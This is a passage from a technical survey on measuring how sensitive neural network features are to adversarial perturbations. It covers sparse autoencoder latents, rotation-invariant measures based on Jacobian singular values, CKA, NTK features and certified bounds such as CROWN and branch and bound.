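This answers Goh on whether useful, non-robust features exist. It doesn't help with a single neuron, because a neuron with a robust usefulness of −0.60 could be like either the ensemble or the mixture. Goh and Ilyas et al. agree that no definition yet separates the two.

The experiments don't depend on the neuron basis, even though Ilyas and colleagues identify a network's features with its penultimate activations. The relabelling experiment attacks the classifier's loss, which is a function of its outputs. In another experiment, they built a training set of "robust" images by changing each image until its whole representation in an adversarially trained network was close, in ℓ2 distance, to that of a target image. Rotation preserves that distance. The basis matters only when one uses these results to draw conclusions about individual features.

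### Sparse autoencoder latents as an alternative

For rotations, an SAE largely solves this problem because it learns its own directions rather than taking the neurons as given. If we rotate a layer's activations and the SAE together, the reconstruction error and sparsity don't change, and each latent remains the same function of the input. The neuron axes therefore have no special role in the training objective.

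Rescaling neurons, however, can change the latents an SAE learns, even if the network's outputs stay the same. An SAE usually minimizes squared reconstruction error, so multiplying one neuron's activation by 10 makes the same relative error in that neuron count 100 times as much.

More seriously, many dictionaries fit the same activations. Suppose the two neurons have JJᵀ = [[1, 0.9], [0.9, 1]] and an input gives r = (1, 1). A dictionary with one latent along each axis represents this input with both latents at 1. A dictionary that also has a latent along the diagonal can represent it with that latent alone, at 1.41. Both reconstructions are exact, but the usual sparsity penalty, the sum of the latents' activations, is 2 for the first and 1.41 for the second. If each active latent is computed by projecting the activations onto its own direction, the most sensitive latent scores 1 in the first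 dictionary and 1.38 in the second. The dictionary that training produces depends on the number of latents, the strength of the penalty and the random initialization.

*SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) trained ten SAEs on the penultimate layer of a ResNet-18 image classifier, with identical settings but different random seeds, and each learned a distinct set of latents. Flovik then used each SAE to weaken the classifier's weights along the latent most associated with a class, and recorded how quickly accuracy on that class fell. The resulting curves were almost identical for all ten SAEs. Some properties of the network therefore do not depend much on which dictionary is used, at least for the dominant latent of each of ten easily distinguished classes. The result provides little evidence about the many weaker latents, and Flovik did not measure their sensitivity to changes in the input.

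The type of SAE also matters. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, compared three types with about 65,000 latents each, all trained on the same layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B. They used an automatic procedure to find the latents that control which country the model assigns to a city, and it selected 12,900 latents in the first type, 2,828 in the second and 3,654 in the third. A claim such as "the model's country features are fragile" would therefore refer to a different set of directions for each type.

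They also removed individual latents in many different texts and recorded how the model's output scores changed. Few latents had an effect in a consistent direction across texts. A latent's own sensitivity is still well defined, but in the middle of a deep network it doesn't correspond to one fixed effect on the output, unlike the sensitivity of a neuron in the penultimate layer.

McCann's preprint reports that one SAE worked on several networks after a rotation. Because this reused a single dictionary, it doesn't show that two SAEs trained separately would find the same latents. The preprint also reports that the directions in separately trained dictionaries match closely without any rotation, with an average best cosine similarity above 0.9 in Pythia-70m. That is hard to reconcile with a random rotation between the networks, because the best match between randomly rotated dictionaries in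 512 dimensions would normally be around 0.2. The result needs independent replication.

Random dictionaries are a useful check on any score for SAE latents. Korznikov and colleagues (2026), cited by Hoang and colleagues, found that SAEs with encoders and decoders frozen at random values performed about as well as trained ones at editing a model's behavior and at predicting properties of a text from a few latents. Those tests don't involve adversarial perturbations, but the same comparison is possible for sensitivity. If an attack moves 60% of trained latents and 60% of random ones, the figure reflects how easily the layer's activations move in general, rather than anything specific to the learned dictionary.

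## Measures that do not depend on rotation

Scoring each neuron measures a layer's sensitivity only along the neuron axes and leaves out every direction in between. The alternative is to consider all directions together and report only quantities that stay the same when the axes rotate.

### The set of reachable changes

At an input x, let D(x) be the set of all changes r(x+δ) − r(x) in a layer's representation r that the allowed perturbations δ can cause. For a unit vector u, the support function

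h(u) = sup u·d, with the supremum over all d in D(x),

is the furthest that this set extends in the direction u. It is also the most that an adversary can raise the feature u·r, and h(−u) is the most that an adversary can lower it, so the sensitivity of u·r is the larger of the two. Neuron i is the feature along the i-th axis. Scoring 512 neurons therefore means reading the support function at 1,024 points, one at each end of every axis.

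A rotation Q turns the set D(x) into Q·D(x). Since Qu·Qd = u·d, the new support function has the same value at Qu as the old one had at u. Any summary that treats all directions alike is therefore rotation-invariant.

Suppose an adversary can make only a few changes to an input, such as replacing one word. In layer A, these changes can shift two neurons by (3, 0) or (0, 3). In layer B, they can also shift them by (3, 3). All four neurons have a sensitivity of 3, but the support function along the diagonal is 2.12 for A and 4.24 for B, because the adversary can raise both neurons at once only in B.

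### The largest displacement

The simplest invariant summary is the largest displacement,

R(x) = sup ‖r(x+δ) − r(x)‖, with the supremum over all δ in Δ.

The length of a vector d is the largest value of u·d over all unit vectors u, so R(x) equals the largest value of the support function. R(x) is therefore the sensitivity of the layer's most sensitive direction, and it equals 3 in layer A and 4.24 in layer B.

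Neuron scores give only a range for R(x), from the largest score to the square root of the sum of the squared scores. Layers A and B lie at opposite ends of this range. For 512 neurons with equal scores, the upper end is about 23 times the lower end.

An attack that searches for R(x) tries to increase ½‖r(x+δ) − r(x)‖², whose gradient with respect to δ is Jᵀ(r(x+δ) − r(x)), where J is the Jacobian of r at x + δ. This gradient is zero at δ = 0 in every network, so the attack has to start from a random perturbation. For a small random δ, the gradient is approximately JᵀJδ. Repeatedly replacing δ with this vector, rescaled to length ε, is a standard procedure called power iteration, and it normally converges to the perturbation with the largest linearized effect. As with a single feature, the displacement that a search finds is only a lower bound on R(x).

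Perturbations that target the classifier's loss can move the representation much less than the largest possible displacement. In the two-neuron layer with JJᵀ = [[1, 0.9], [0.9, 1]], the neurons' sum is much more sensitive than their difference. If the classifier's score is r₁ − r₂, an ℓ2 attack on the score moves the representation by about 0.32ε, although a displacement of 1.38ε is possible. *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators* (2025) shows that, in networks that map functions to functions, an error-driven attack points along the most sensitive input direction only if the current error has a large enough component along the direction in which that input change moves the output.

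R(x) also counts movement that has no effect on any class score. With 512 neurons and ten classes, the penultimate layer has at least 502 independent directions of such movement. For six attacks on image classifiers, *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) similarly splits the change in a matrix describing the network's computation into a part that is visible in the class scores and a part that is not.

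### Singular values of the Jacobian

For an ℓ2 adversary with a small budget ε, D(x) is approximately an ellipsoid, and the singular values of the Jacobian J determine the lengths of its axes. In the singular value decomposition, J is a sum of terms σᵢuᵢpᵢᵀ, where the pᵢ are perpendicular unit vectors in the input space and the uᵢ are perpendicular unit vectors in the representation space. A perturbation of εpᵢ moves the representation by about εσᵢ along uᵢ, so the largest displacement is about εσ₁, where σ₁ is the largest singular value.

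Rotating the representation replaces J with QJ. This rotates the uᵢ but leaves the singular values and the input patterns pᵢ unchanged. In the two-neuron layer, the singular values are 1.38 and 0.32 in any rotated basis.

For an ℓ∞ adversary, D(x) is approximately the image of a cube, and h(u) is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the entries of Jᵀu. The largest displacement has no simple formula, but with d input coordinates its linearized value is at most εσ₁√d, because the cube fits inside a ball of radius ε√d.

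The sum of the squared singular values equals the sum of the neurons' squared gradient lengths. A rotation can redistribute this total among the features but cannot change it. In the two-neuron layer, the total is 1 + 1 = 2 for the neurons and 1.9 + 0.1 = 2 for their sum and difference. The square root of the total is the Frobenius norm, which *Beyond Confidence* (2026) uses as an overall measure of how strongly a language model's output probabilities respond to changes in a hidden state.

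The Frobenius norm describes the effect of random perturbations better than that of worst-case ones. If the two-neuron layer takes an image with 3,072 values as input, a random perturbation of length ε moves the layer's output by about ε·√(2/3,072) ≈ 0.026ε, while the worst perturbation of the same length moves it 54 times as far. *JIVE* (2026) reports the same contrast in image generators, where random perturbations generally don't change the final image because most of their length falls along directions with small singular values.

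The singular values also give an effective number of sensitive directions,

N = (Σσᵢ²)² / Σσᵢ⁴.

If k singular values are equal and the rest are zero, N equals k. The two-neuron layer has N = 4/3.62 ≈ 1.1, so it has little more than one sensitive direction even though both neurons are sensitive. A layer of 256 neurons with perpendicular gradients, half with sensitivity 2 and half with 0, has N = 128 in every rotated basis.

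### Measured directions of sensitivity

In *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard*, McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) used singular vectors to compare networks that predict brain activity. Each model fed the activations of one network layer into a linear regression that predicted fMRI responses to photographs. For the 50 best-predicted voxels (small volumes of brain) in a region, they computed the Jacobian of the predictions with respect to the pixels and compared the input patterns given by its singular vectors between models.

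The leading patterns of different standard networks were nearly perpendicular, although the networks predicted the brain data about equally well. Two random directions among the 150,528 pixel values would also be nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.003, so the standard networks seem to share almost none of their most sensitive directions. The patterns of adversarially trained networks overlapped more with each other, but only modestly with those of standard networks.

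One of their comparisons is invariant to more than rotations. They kept as many singular vectors as there were voxels, so the subspace they compared is normally the full span of the 50 gradients, which no invertible mixing or rescaling of the voxels could change. The leading singular vector alone can change under these transformations.

McNeal and Ratan Murty also derive how the leading pattern p₁ relates to attacks on single outputs. If φ is the angle between p₁ and an output's gradient, a perturbation along p₁ changes that output |cos φ| times as much as a perturbation designed for it. In the two-neuron layer, φ is about 13 degrees for both neurons, so one perturbation changes each of them by 97% of the maximum. They note that the relation is only first-order and may not hold where the network is strongly nonlinear.

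In *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) counted the directions in which attacks changed a network's activations. They subtracted attacked activations from clean ones and counted the principal components needed to explain 95% of the variance in the differences. In the early layers of their image classifiers, adversarial perturbations increased this number much more than natural corruptions such as blur did. The increase was larger in networks whose neurons they had trained to respond less selectively to particular classes, and those networks were also more vulnerable to attack.

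This count differs from N because it pools all images. If 100 images each moved the same distance, each in a direction perpendicular to all the others, N would be 1 for every image, but the pooled count would be about 95. A change that raises every neuron's activation by the same amount has only one dimension, so a low count doesn't imply that the perturbation affects fewer units, as Leavitt and Morcos suggest it does.

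### Rotation invariance without scale invariance

Singular values still depend on the scale of the neurons. Multiplying the first neuron of the two-neuron layer by 10 changes JJᵀ to [[100, 9], [9, 1]]. The singular values change from 1.38 and 0.32 to 10.04 and 0.43, and N falls from 1.1 to 1.004. Dividing that neuron's outgoing weights by 10 keeps the network's output the same, so the apparent loss of a sensitive direction comes only from the rescaling.

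Dividing by the overall size of the representation only partly solves this. In *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026) divide the average displacement under attack by the typical distance between two clean inputs. This cancels the effect of rescaling the whole layer, but not of rescaling a single neuron. If one neuron's activations were a thousand times larger than the others', both distances would depend almost entirely on that neuron. Another of their measures, the share of attacked inputs whose clean version is among the ten nearest clean points, has the same limitation.

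They trained 48 small networks on MNIST, three of them on clean images and each of the other 45 against one of three single-step attacks at one of five budgets. They report that displacement and accuracy under attack can rank the defences in opposite orders. The networks trained against their "ℓ∞" attack lost the least accuracy under the attack they had trained on, but their representations moved furthest.

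However, the comparison behind this reversal used attacks of unequal strength. The ℓ∞ attack scales the gradient so that only its largest entry reaches ε, whereas FGSM moves every pixel by ε. At the same ε, an undefended network lost 5.5 percentage points of accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack and 23.2 under FGSM. Ismalej and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the choice of attack. When every network faced FGSM at the largest budget, the two measures agreed.

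| Training | Accuracy lost (percentage points) | Normalized displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 85.6 | 0.414 |
| ℓ∞ attack | 72.1 | 0.300 |
| FGSM | 32.6 | 0.206 |

Ismalej and colleagues measured these displacements after mapping each network's activations nonlinearly to three dimensions, and the attacks targeted the loss. So the displacements are also not estimates of R(x) in the activation space.

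### Eigenvalues that survive every invertible linear change

Dividing each neuron's sensitivity by its standard deviation corrects for scale, but the result depends on the choice of axes. Singular values avoid that dependence without correcting for scale. Dividing by the standard deviation in every direction at once solves both problems. This is a mathematical derivation and doesn't show that the scores are useful in practice.

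Let G be the average of JJᵀ over inputs, and let Σ be the covariance matrix of the activations. For a feature v·r, the quantity vᵀGv is the average squared linearized sensitivity to an ℓ2 adversary with ε = 1, and vᵀΣv is the feature's variance. Their ratio is the squared sensitivity in units of the feature's own variation. The largest and smallest values of this ratio are the largest and smallest solutions λ of the generalized eigenvalue problem

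Gv = λΣv.

The square root of λ is the root-mean-square sensitivity in standard deviations, per unit of ε. No invertible matrix M can change these eigenvalues.

1. If M replaces r with Mr, it replaces J with MJ, G with MGMᵀ and Σ with MΣMᵀ.
2. For a solution v of the original problem, let v′ = (Mᵀ)⁻¹v, so that Mᵀv′ = v.
3. Then MGMᵀv′ = MGv = λMΣv = λMΣMᵀv′, so v′ solves the new problem with the same λ.
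4. The new feature v′·(Mr) equals v·r, so each solution is still the same function of the input.

Now give the two neurons unequal variances, with G = [[1, 0.9], [0.9, 1]] and Σ = diag(4, 0.25). The neurons are uncorrelated and have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. Whitening, which divides each neuron by its standard deviation here, turns the problem into an ordinary eigenvalue problem for the matrix [[0.25, 0.9], [0.9, 4]]. Its trace is 4.25 and its determinant is 0.19, so

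λ = (4.25 ± √(4.25² − 4 × 0.19))/2 ≈ 4.20 and 0.045.

The square roots are 2.05 and 0.21.

| Pair of features | Normalized sensitivities |
|---|---|
| r₁ and r₂ | 0.50 and 2.00 |
| Sum and difference | 0.95 and 0.22 |
| 0.11r₁ + 1.95r₂ and 0.49r₁ − 0.44r₂ | 2.05 and 0.21 |

The neuron scores come close to the maximum but do not reveal the most robust feature, which is less than half as sensitive as r₁. The scores for the sum and difference come close to the minimum but do not reveal the most fragile feature. Solving the eigenvalue problem gives 2.05 and 0.21 from either pair, even if r₁ is first multiplied by 10.

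*Discriminating image representations with principal distortions* (Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues, 2024), a paper on vision, uses a closely related measure of local sensitivity, the Fisher information. This describes how well an ideal observer could detect a small change in an image from noisy activations. For Gaussian noise with a constant covariance matrix C, the Fisher information is JᵀC⁻¹J. If C were the activation covariance Σ, the nonzero eigenvalues of this matrix would be the λ's for a single input.

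In their experiments, however, the noise has the same size in every neuron. The Fisher information then reduces to JᵀJ, whose eigenvalues are the squared singular values of J and so depend on scale. *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations* (2017) used the eigenvectors with the largest and smallest eigenvalues of such a matrix to predict which image changes people would find most and least visible.

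### What the eigenvalue measure costs

Dividing by the variance inflates the scores of directions that hardly vary. A direction with a raw sensitivity of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.01 scores 5, well above anything in the two-neuron example. If the variance is zero, the eigenvalue is infinite or undefined.

Adding a small constant to every variance prevents this but, as with single neurons, makes the scores depend on scale again. Replacing Σ with Σ + ηG, where η is a small positive constant, would preserve the invariance. Each λ would become λ/(1 + ηλ), so the order would stay the same and no score would exceed 1/√η. This result is also a derivation, and the replacement would not improve a poor estimate of Σ.

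Estimating Σ takes a lot of data. Suppose 512 uncorrelated neurons each have a true variance of one and are equally sensitive. Random-matrix theory predicts that a covariance matrix estimated from 1,000 images would have variances between about 0.08 and 2.9, depending on the direction. The normalized sensitivities would then appear to differ by a factor of six, although they are equal. With 50,000 images, the factor would be about 1.2.

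The Jacobian describes only very small perturbations. A ReLU neuron that is off adds nothing to G at that input, even if a slightly larger perturbation would switch it on. Even the largest eigenvalue is therefore not an upper bound on sensitivity over a finite budget. Bounding that sensitivity requires a certified bound for the chosen direction.

Averaging over inputs can also hide the worst case. If a feature with a standard deviation of 1 has a linearized sensitivity of 0.1 on 99% of inputs and 10 on the other 1%, its root-mean-square sensitivity is about 1. Solving the eigenvalue problem separately at each input, with the same Σ, would reveal the outliers and keep the invariance.

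G and Σ do not depend on the labels, so the most robust feature may be useless for classification. One can compute the usefulness of each eigenvector feature afterwards, which helps with Goh's mixtures of a useful, robust feature and a useless, fragile one. If a layer's two neurons are the mixtures m₁ and m₂, the eigenvectors recover the original features. The robust feature has a normalized sensitivity of 0.2 and a usefulness of 0.8, and the fragile one has a normalized sensitivity of 3 and a usefulness of 0.

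In Goh's other construction, an ensemble of many weakly useful features that are all equally sensitive, all the eigenvalues are equal, so the eigenvectors are arbitrary and don't identify the ensemble. But the equal eigenvalues do show that no feature in the layer is more robust than the others. The method therefore distinguishes Goh's two constructions in these simple linear examples, though real layers may not clearly match one or the other.

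An eigenvector usually mixes all the neurons in a layer and may not correspond to anything a person would recognize. Bau and colleagues found that a random rotation removed most of the concept detectors they had counted, which gives some reason for pessimism. An eigenvector isn't a random direction, but nothing in its definition makes it likely to match a human concept.

### Similarity measures have the wrong invariance for attacks

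Researchers who compare the representations of two networks also want results that don't depend on the neuron basis. A common choice is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues proposed in 2019. Let X and Y contain the two sets of activations for the same inputs, with one row per input and each column shifted to mean zero. In its linear form, with K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ,

CKA = Tr(KL) / √(Tr(KK)·Tr(LL)).

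Rotating X leaves K unchanged because XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ. A factor applied to all of X cancels in the ratio, but a factor applied to a single neuron does not. Linear CKA therefore has the same invariances as a displacement divided by the overall size of the representation.

The CKA between clean and attacked activations is not a reliable measure of an attack's effect, because it stays the same even when only one of the two sets rotates. Suppose a layer gives +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and an attack swaps the two values on every input. Every entry of K is a product of two activations, so the swap leaves K unchanged and CKA is 1, which means perfect similarity. CKA is also 1 if an attack adds the same large vector to all the activations, because centering removes the shift. A measure of displacement should be unchanged by a rotation only if that rotation applies to both the clean and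 attacked activations.

CKA can compare the clean activations of two networks without depending on rotation, but it doesn't measure their sensitivity. Feather and colleagues point out that similarity measures usually compare images that are far apart, and that representations with similar global structure can respond very differently to small changes. Their method searches for two small image changes that best separate a set of models by how sensitive each model is to one change relative to the other. Among four related models of early vision, the optimized changes produced clearly different sensitivity ratios, while random changes did not.

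### Features defined by the function

Tsilivis and Kempe avoid the neuron basis altogether by defining features through the neural tangent kernel (NTK). For a network f with weights w and a single output, the kernel is

Θ(x, x′) = ∇w f(x) · ∇w f(x′),

the dot product of the output's gradients with respect to the weights at two inputs. It is large when a training step on one input strongly changes the output for the other. As Cagnetta, Oliveira and colleagues (2023), in *Kernels, Data & Physics*, explain, with suitable initialization the kernel of an infinitely wide network no longer depends on the particular weights and stays constant during training.

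Under squared loss, training such a network to the end amounts to kernel regression, and its prediction splits into a sum of features:

1. Compute the kernel for every pair of training inputs X, which gives a matrix Θ(X, X).
2. Find the eigenvectors kᵢ and eigenvalues κᵢ of this matrix.
3. Define feature i as f⁽ⁱ⁾(x) = (1/κᵢ)·Θ(x, X)kᵢ·(kᵢ·Y), where Y contains the training labels.

On the training inputs, f⁽ⁱ⁾ is the component of the label vector along kᵢ, and the features add up to Y. On new inputs, they add up to the network's prediction. The architecture and training data fully determine the features, so the choice of axes within a layer does not affect them. Their definition also uses the labels, unlike that of the eigenvectors of Gv = λΣv.

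Tsilivis and Kempe computed these features for MNIST and for the CIFAR-10 task of telling cars from airplanes, using fully connected kernels with up to five layers and convolutional kernels with one or two. They scored the first 100 features by their accuracy on held-out images, both clean and perturbed by FGSM with ε = 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. Many features classified clean images better than chance but were not robust. The robust ones were mostly those with the largest eigenvalues, which training fits first.

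The features looked similar across architectures. On CIFAR-10, the fourth feature seemed to represent an image's dominant colour and the fifth its horizontal edges, whereas the useful but non-robust features looked like noise. The robustness scores are only upper bounds because they come from a single FGSM step.

They then built new kernels from only the most robust features. For cars and airplanes, these kernels were somewhat robust, and most robust with an intermediate number of features. On MNIST, they could not reach non-trivial accuracy without losing robustness.

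There is good evidence that the fixed kernel describes the networks it is meant for. Perturbations computed from the kernel alone reduced the accuracy of two-layer networks about as much as perturbations computed from the networks themselves, eventually to 0%. The networks had 1,000 or 10,000 hidden neurons and were trained with a small learning rate, which keeps them close to the infinite-width theory.

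In more typical networks, the kernel changes during training. Tsilivis and Kempe tracked this change in a six-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, using a formula equivalent to one minus CKA without the centering step. Under adversarial training, the kernel rotated further than under standard training but settled after a few epochs, and its weight shifted towards the top 20 eigenvalues. The features they scored for robustness came from fixed kernels, so those scores don't carry over directly to a network whose kernel changes.

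The kernel of a finite network also depends partly on how the network is parameterized. Rotating the penultimate layer leaves the kernel unchanged, but rescaling a neuron changes it. For a network that computes v·ReLU(u·x) with positive u, v and inputs, the kernel is (u² + v²)·x·x′. Its coefficient is 2 for u = v = 1 and 100.01 for u = 10 and v = 0.1, although both settings compute the same function. In a network with many neurons, rescaling one can also change the kernel's eigenvectors, and therefore the features.

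## Certified bounds on a single feature

An attack shows that a feature can move at least so far, and the Jacobian describes only very small perturbations. Neither limits how far the feature can move within a finite budget, but a certificate does. It consists of two numbers, L and U, and a proof that f(x+δ) stays between them for every δ in the perturbation set. The sensitivity then satisfies

S(x) ≤ max( U − f(x), f(x) − L ).

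If an attack moves a neuron by 0.7 and a certificate limits the movement to 0.9, the true sensitivity lies between 0.7 and 0.9.

The same two limits also bound the label-based scores. The product y·f(x+δ) is at least L for an input with label +1 and at least −U for an input with label −1. Averaging these lower bounds over a sample gives a lower bound on robust usefulness for that sample, while an attack gives an upper bound. If L is above zero, no allowed perturbation can flip the feature's sign. If the upper limit on a ReLU neuron's pre-activation is below zero, the neuron stays off under every allowed perturbation, so it is insensitive at that input. A zero gradient doesn't prove this, because it might only mean that the attack's search had stalled.

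Proving that feature A is more sensitive than feature B requires an attack value for A that exceeds the certified bound for B. In the earlier example, the true sensitivities are 1.0 for A and 0.8 for B, but the attack on A finds only 0.60. No valid certificate for B can go below 0.8, so even a perfect certificate would not prove that A is more sensitive. A stronger attack that moved A by 0.90, combined with a certificate that limited B to 0.85, would prove it.

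### Interval propagation

The simplest certificates come from carrying a lower and an upper limit for every neuron forward through the network.

1. Give each input coordinate the range from xᵢ − ε to xᵢ + ε.
2. For the upper limit of a neuron's weighted sum, use the upper limit of every input with a positive weight and the lower limit of every input with a negative weight. For the lower limit, do the reverse.
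3. Apply the ReLU to both limits.
4. Use the results as the input ranges for the next layer.

With an ℓ∞ budget, this method is exact for neurons in the first hidden layer, because the adversary can set each input coordinate independently. For the neuron with w = (3, 4) and z = −1, a budget of 0.5 gives a pre-activation between −4.5 and 2.5 and an activation between 0 and 2.5, which is its true range. From the second layer on, the limits remain valid but are usually too wide, because the method treats the neurons of a layer as if they could all reach their extreme values at once.

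A network with a single input x between −1 and 1 shows what this can do to a ranking. It has two hidden neurons, h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(−x), and two features,

A = h₁ + h₂ and B = 1.5(h₁ − h₂).

For every x, at least one of the neurons is off, so A equals |x| and B equals 1.5x. At x = 0, with a budget of 1, the sensitivity is 1 for A and 1.5 for B.

Interval propagation gives each hidden neuron a range from 0 to 1, so it puts A between 0 and 2, and B between −1.5 and 1.5. A cannot reach 2, because both neurons would have to equal 1, which would require x to be 1 and −1 at the same time. The bounds for B are exact because its extremes need one neuron at 1 and the other at 0, which is possible. Ranking the features by these bounds would put A first, although B is more sensitive.

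### Linear relaxation

The remedy is to track how each neuron depends on the input. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, which encloses each activation function between two straight lines. For a ReLU neuron whose pre-activation z lies between l and u, there are three cases.

- If l ≥ 0, the neuron is always on and its output is exactly z.
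- If u ≤ 0, the neuron is always off and its output is exactly 0.
- Otherwise the neuron is unstable. The upper line, u(z − l)/(u − l), joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The lower line is az, for any slope a between 0 and 1.

To find an upper bound on a feature, CROWN starts from the feature's weights on the neurons of the layer it reads. It replaces each neuron with its upper line if the weight is positive and its lower line if the weight is negative, which gives a linear function of the previous layer. Repeating this back to the input gives a linear function that is never below the feature within the perturbation set. The upper bound is this function's maximum over the set, which equals its value at x plus ε times the dual norm of its weights, as for a linear feature. Swapping the upper and lower lines gives the lower bound.

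The lines require l and u for every earlier neuron, so CROWN has to bound the neurons of the first hidden layer, then those of the second, and so on. Certifying a classifier therefore also produces bounds for every hidden neuron.

Other directions need one extra calculation each. In *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations*, Maleki, Sadig and colleagues (2026) write the difference between two class scores as c·z, where z is now the vector of hidden activations. Replacing c with a unit vector u gives a bound for the feature u·z. A latent in a sparse autoencoder with a ReLU encoder is a neuron in an additional layer.

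In the small network, both hidden neurons have l = −1 and u = 1. Their upper lines are (1 + x)/2 and (1 − x)/2, which add up to 1, so the bound for A is the true value. The lower line matters for B because h₂ has a negative weight. If the lower line has slope a, the upper bound for B is 1.5 × (1 + a), reached at x = 1. Zhang, Weng and colleagues set a = 1 when u is at least as large as |l| and a = 0 otherwise, which minimizes the area between the lower line and the ReLU. Here u = |l|, so their rule gives a = 1 and a bound of 3, which is worse than the interval bound. Setting a = 0 gives the exact bound, 1.5.

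| | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| True sensitivity at x = 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Interval propagation | 2 | 1.5 |
| Linear relaxation, a = 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Linear relaxation, a = 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Gradient attack started at x = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient attack from a random start | 1 | 1.5 |

A gradient attack started at 0 finds no change in either feature if the software sets the derivative of the ReLU at 0 to 0, as is common. From any other starting point, it finds the true maximum. The attack value of 1.5 for B exceeds the relaxed bound of 1 for A, which proves that B is more sensitive. The interval bound of 2 for A is too loose to prove this.

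All the bounds in the table are valid, so a researcher can compute several for each feature and keep the smallest. The researcher can also search for the best slopes. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how α,β-CROWN, a later verifier, does this by treating the slope as a variable to optimize.

The proof that B is more sensitive holds only in raw units. If x is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1 over the data, A has a standard deviation of 0.29 and B has one of 0.87. Measured in standard deviations, A's sensitivity is 3.46 and B's is 1.73, so A is more sensitive. Certificates remove the uncertainty about the search, but researchers still have to choose the scale.

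### Boxes around neurons

Interval limits confine the representation to a box whose sides are parallel to the neuron axes, so bounds that use only this box depend on the choice of basis. In the earlier two-neuron layer, each neuron has a sensitivity of 1 per unit of ε. The layer's most sensitive direction is the neurons' normalized sum, at 1.38, and its least sensitive is their normalized difference, at 0.32. A box that lets each neuron move up or down by 1 gives the same bound for both, (1 + 1)/√2 = 1.41, which is almost exact for the sum but 4.5 times too high for the difference.

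Linear relaxation largely avoids this if the difference itself is the objective. If both neurons are stable and depend linearly on the input, their gradients partly cancel when subtracted, and the bound is 0.32. But the relaxation still derives the lines for each unstable neuron from that neuron's own limits, so some of the looseness can return. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) lists this as one source of loose bounds, because a box ignores correlations between neurons. Maleki and colleagues address it by adding constraints on the products of selected pairs of activations.

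### The relaxation gap

In 2019, Salman and colleagues tested how tight these bounds could become. They showed that many existing methods belong to one family, which relaxes the activation functions one layer at a time. For a ReLU network, the tightest method in this family solves linear programs to bound every hidden neuron. Running it took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 machines.

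One experiment bounded the size of the smallest perturbation that makes a classifier fail, for ten images from each dataset. PGD gave the upper bound and the relaxation gave the certified lower bound. On MNIST, the upper bound was 1.5 to 5 times the lower bound for networks with ordinary or adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, it was 1.5 to 2 times the lower bound. The best relaxation was only slightly tighter than one that required much less computation.

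Another experiment bounded the share of MNIST test images on which an adversary can cause an error. The networks in the following table have two hidden layers of 100 neurons each. The exact solver had an hour for each problem and ran out of time on the first two networks, so its results for them are ranges.

| Training | ε | PGD | Exact solver | Best relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | at least 20.4% | 20.4% to 48.7% | at most 65.7% |
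| Adversarial, with PGD | 0.1 | at least 15.9% | 16.3% to 34.4% | at most 61.6% |
| With a relaxed bound in the loss | 0.1 | at least 13.4% | 14.5% | at most 17.2% |

In the first two rows, the relaxation leaves about 45% of the images undecided. In the third row, training has made the network easy to certify. The exact answer there shows that PGD missed vulnerable images making up 1.1% of the test set, and that the relaxation failed to certify robust images making up another 2.8%. Training for certifiability changes the features, so it doesn't help to measure an existing one.

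These results describe whole classifiers. The gap for a neuron in the penultimate layer is probably similar, since only a linear layer separates it from the class scores. The gap should be smaller for neurons in earlier layers, and it disappears in the first hidden layer.

If certificates overstate sensitivity by a factor of g, then even with perfect attacks they can prove which of two features is more sensitive only when the true sensitivities differ by more than a factor of g. Features with sensitivities of 1.4 and 1.0 therefore remain unordered when g = 1.5, as do features with sensitivities of 4.9 and 1.0 when g = 5.

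### Branch and bound

Exact answers are possible in principle because a ReLU network is linear wherever each of its neurons stays either on or off. Branch and bound therefore splits the problem by neuron state. Ren and colleagues describe the procedure as follows.

1. Compute a relaxed bound for the whole problem. If it proves the claim, stop.
2. Otherwise choose an unstable neuron and create two subproblems, one with the neuron on and one with it off. The neuron is now linear in both.
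3. Compute a relaxed bound for each subproblem, and split again where the bound is still too loose.
4. The claim holds for the original problem once it holds for every subproblem.

In the small network, a single split on h₁ is enough. If h₁ is on, x is positive, so h₂ must be off, which gives A = x and B = 1.5x. If h₁ is off, x is at most zero, which gives A = −x and B = 1.5x. Even interval propagation now gives the exact sensitivities, 1 for A and 1.5 for B.

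To use this on a feature, a researcher cuts the network after the chosen layer and adds the direction u as its last linear layer. The feature is then an ordinary output, and the verifier can test a claim such as "no allowed perturbation raises this output by more than 0.9". Repeating the test with other thresholds narrows the interval. If the claim is false, a complete verifier eventually returns a perturbation that violates it, and this perturbation also raises the attack value.

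The obstacle is the number of subproblems, which can reach 2^k with k unstable neurons, or about a billion for k = 30, although many branches end early. The general problem is NP-complete, and Zhang, Weng and colleagues report that Reluplex, an early exact verifier, could take several hours on a network with 300 neurons. CROWN, which computes a looser bound, took about a minute on one processor core for a network with over 10,000 neurons.

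Much recent work therefore tries to use fewer or faster calculations. Ren and colleagues split several neurons at once and skip the intermediate steps, since further splits nearly always tighten the bound. On 500 problems from MNIST and CIFAR-10, this reduced average verification time by 17% to 30%. Maleki and colleagues use constraints that give tighter bounds than linear programming and need less computation than semidefinite programming, a much slower relaxation that considers all pairs of variables together. They also apply their slower methods only to the classes that faster ones cannot settle. On one MNIST network, this cut the average time by up to 86% and certified as many images as semidefinite programming did.

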